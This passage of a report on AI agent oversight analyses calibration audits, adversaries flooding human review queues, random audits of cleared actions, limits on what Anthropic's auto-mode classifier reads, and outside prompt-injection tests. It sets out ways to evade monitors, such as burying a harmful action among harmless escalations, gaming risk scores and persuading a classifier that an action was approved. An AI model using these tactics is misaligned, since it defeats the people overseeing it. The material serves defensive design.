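Rabanser and colleagues propose auditing the confidence that a model reports. An auditor supplies labelled examples, and the company calculates how far the model's confidence differs from its accuracy within each range of confidence. The company then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it calculated these figures correctly from the deployed model, without disclosing the model.

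Checking each confidence range separately is important because the affected group may be small. In the loan data, it was about 2% of cases. The model's overall expected calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the error in the range the manipulation targeted was 0.11.

The audit works only if the auditor's examples include enough people from the affected group. A poor result doesn't prove bad intent, since ordinary miscalibration can also produce it. The audit would also miss an operator who left the confidence unchanged and applied a stricter threshold to one group. Computing time is another obstacle. The proof took 0.42 seconds per example for the loan model but an estimated 333 seconds for an image model, so 1,000 images would take almost four days. A language model used as a monitor would typically be more than a hundred times larger than that image model.

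### Flooding the reviewers

Suppose reviewers can handle 200 cases a day and a monitor normally escalates 150. An adversary then gets the monitor to escalate 850 harmless actions as well, for a total of 1,000. If the system selects cases for review at random, a harmful action among the 1,000 has a 20% chance of being reviewed. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions they review, they have an 18% chance of catching this one.

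If unreviewed actions run by default, the harmful action gets through 82% of the time, compared with 10% before the flood. If the system blocks unreviewed actions, the harmful one gets through only 2% of the time, because a reviewer has to both see it and mistakenly approve it. But the system then blocks 800 actions a day without review, including about 120 of the 150 it would normally have escalated, which lets the adversary disrupt legitimate work.

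Reviewing the highest-risk cases first helps if the harmful action scores above the filler, but an adversary who can influence the scores may be able to prevent that. Limiting the number of reviews per source doesn't depend on the scores. If all 850 extra cases come from one account and the system reviews at most 50 a day from any account, the number of cases to review returns to 200 and everyone else's cases get a review. The system can hold or block the account's other 800. The limit fails if the adversary controls enough accounts, since 17 accounts could send 50 cases each and add the same 850 reviews. The limit can also delay a legitimate user who has an unusually busy day.

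A flood of actions can make each review less reliable as well as less likely. Turan simulated an attack in which one malicious action follows many harmless ones, using the same assumed decline in reviewers' reliability as the earlier simulation. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action got approval 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones, and the rate eventually reached about 80%. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but its success rate still reached the same maximum by about 250.

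Overload may also go unnoticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can outpace human review long before any particular failure gets through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that hiring more reviewers can't solve the problem if submissions grow at a compound rate and review capacity grows linearly. It recommends limiting how much work reaches reviewers, so that overload leads to an explicit decision about which cases to admit instead of a hidden drop in quality.

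*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes setting a maximum escalation rate in advance. Exceeding it would either narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Narrowing the agent's permissions reduces the number of cases. A second approver could catch some of the first one's mistakes but would double the work, so a team that can do 200 reviews could decide only 100 of the 1,000 cases.

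### Random audits of cleared actions

An adversary can keep its actions out of the review queue by keeping both signals low. Random audits can find some of these actions because the selection doesn't depend on either signal. As long as the selection is unpredictable, the adversary can't avoid an audit by manipulating the monitor.

Suppose 50 harmful actions are among 100,000 that a monitor confidently clears. Reviewers audit 2% of the cleared actions and catch 90% of the harmful ones they see. Each harmful action has a 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting at least one is

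1 − (1 − 0.018)^50 = 59.7%.

Auditing 6.5% of actions would raise the chance of detecting at least one of the 50 harmful actions to about 95%. If the adversary needs only one harmful action to succeed, a 2% audit detects it only 1.8% of the time, so random audits are much better at revealing a repeated attack than at stopping a single one. If reviewers caught 45% of the harmful actions they audited instead of 90%, the chance that a 2% audit would detect at least one of the 50 would fall to 36%.

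The audit's 2,000 reviews add a loss of 4,000 in the running example. On average it finds 0.9 of the 50 harmful actions, so its value depends on what the operator does after a detection. If one detection let the operator prevent all the harm from the attack, the expected saving would be 59.7% of 5,000, or about 3,000. The audit would then be worthwhile only if each missed harmful action caused a loss above about 134, instead of 100. An operator could audit payments and deletions more often than low-stakes, reversible actions, provided the adversary can't disguise which kind an action is.

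### Limiting what the monitor reads

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier so that the agent can't persuade it that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it. Anthropic also withholds tool results to keep out instructions planted in web pages and files. Withholding both matters more because the classifier's first stage answers without reasoning, like the fast decision models that misleading comments fooled so often.

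In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the users' messages in the classifier's input.

Without tool outputs, the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job the agent found in a query from one it invented. Yang and colleagues also found, in tests of permission checks, that tool outputs reduced misses once users had stated their limits, so withholding them can remove useful evidence as well as attacks.

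The program can recover some of that evidence by looking up specific facts. Anthropic now gives the classifier the current state of a code repository before a command that could discard work, and checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. A web page can't change these facts by making claims about them.

Planted instructions can still influence the agent, which does read tool results. A separate probe scans the results and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent. An attack has to get past the probe and lead the agent to propose an action that the classifier accepts. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's instructions look like a user's request, so auto mode checks the task when the first agent delegates it.

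An operator can prohibit the most serious actions outright instead of having the classifier judge each one. Anthropic has designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. An adversary cannot get a prohibited action approved unless the classifier fails to recognise it. Users with a legitimate reason for such a transfer must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

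### Testing by outsiders

Apollo Research's two-week test of auto mode, described earlier, led to changes that cut the miss rate on its synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. At a starting miss rate of 12%, the results on attacks that Anthropic had never seen imply that the changes let the classifier catch roughly six more attacks per 100 but made it miss two it had caught before. Operators should therefore rerun old attacks after every change. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

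Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against three Claude models without auto mode, and none succeeded with it, so the test could show little about how much auto mode's monitor helped. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older agent model, Claude Opus 4.7. An adversary who optimised them against the monitor's own scores might do better.
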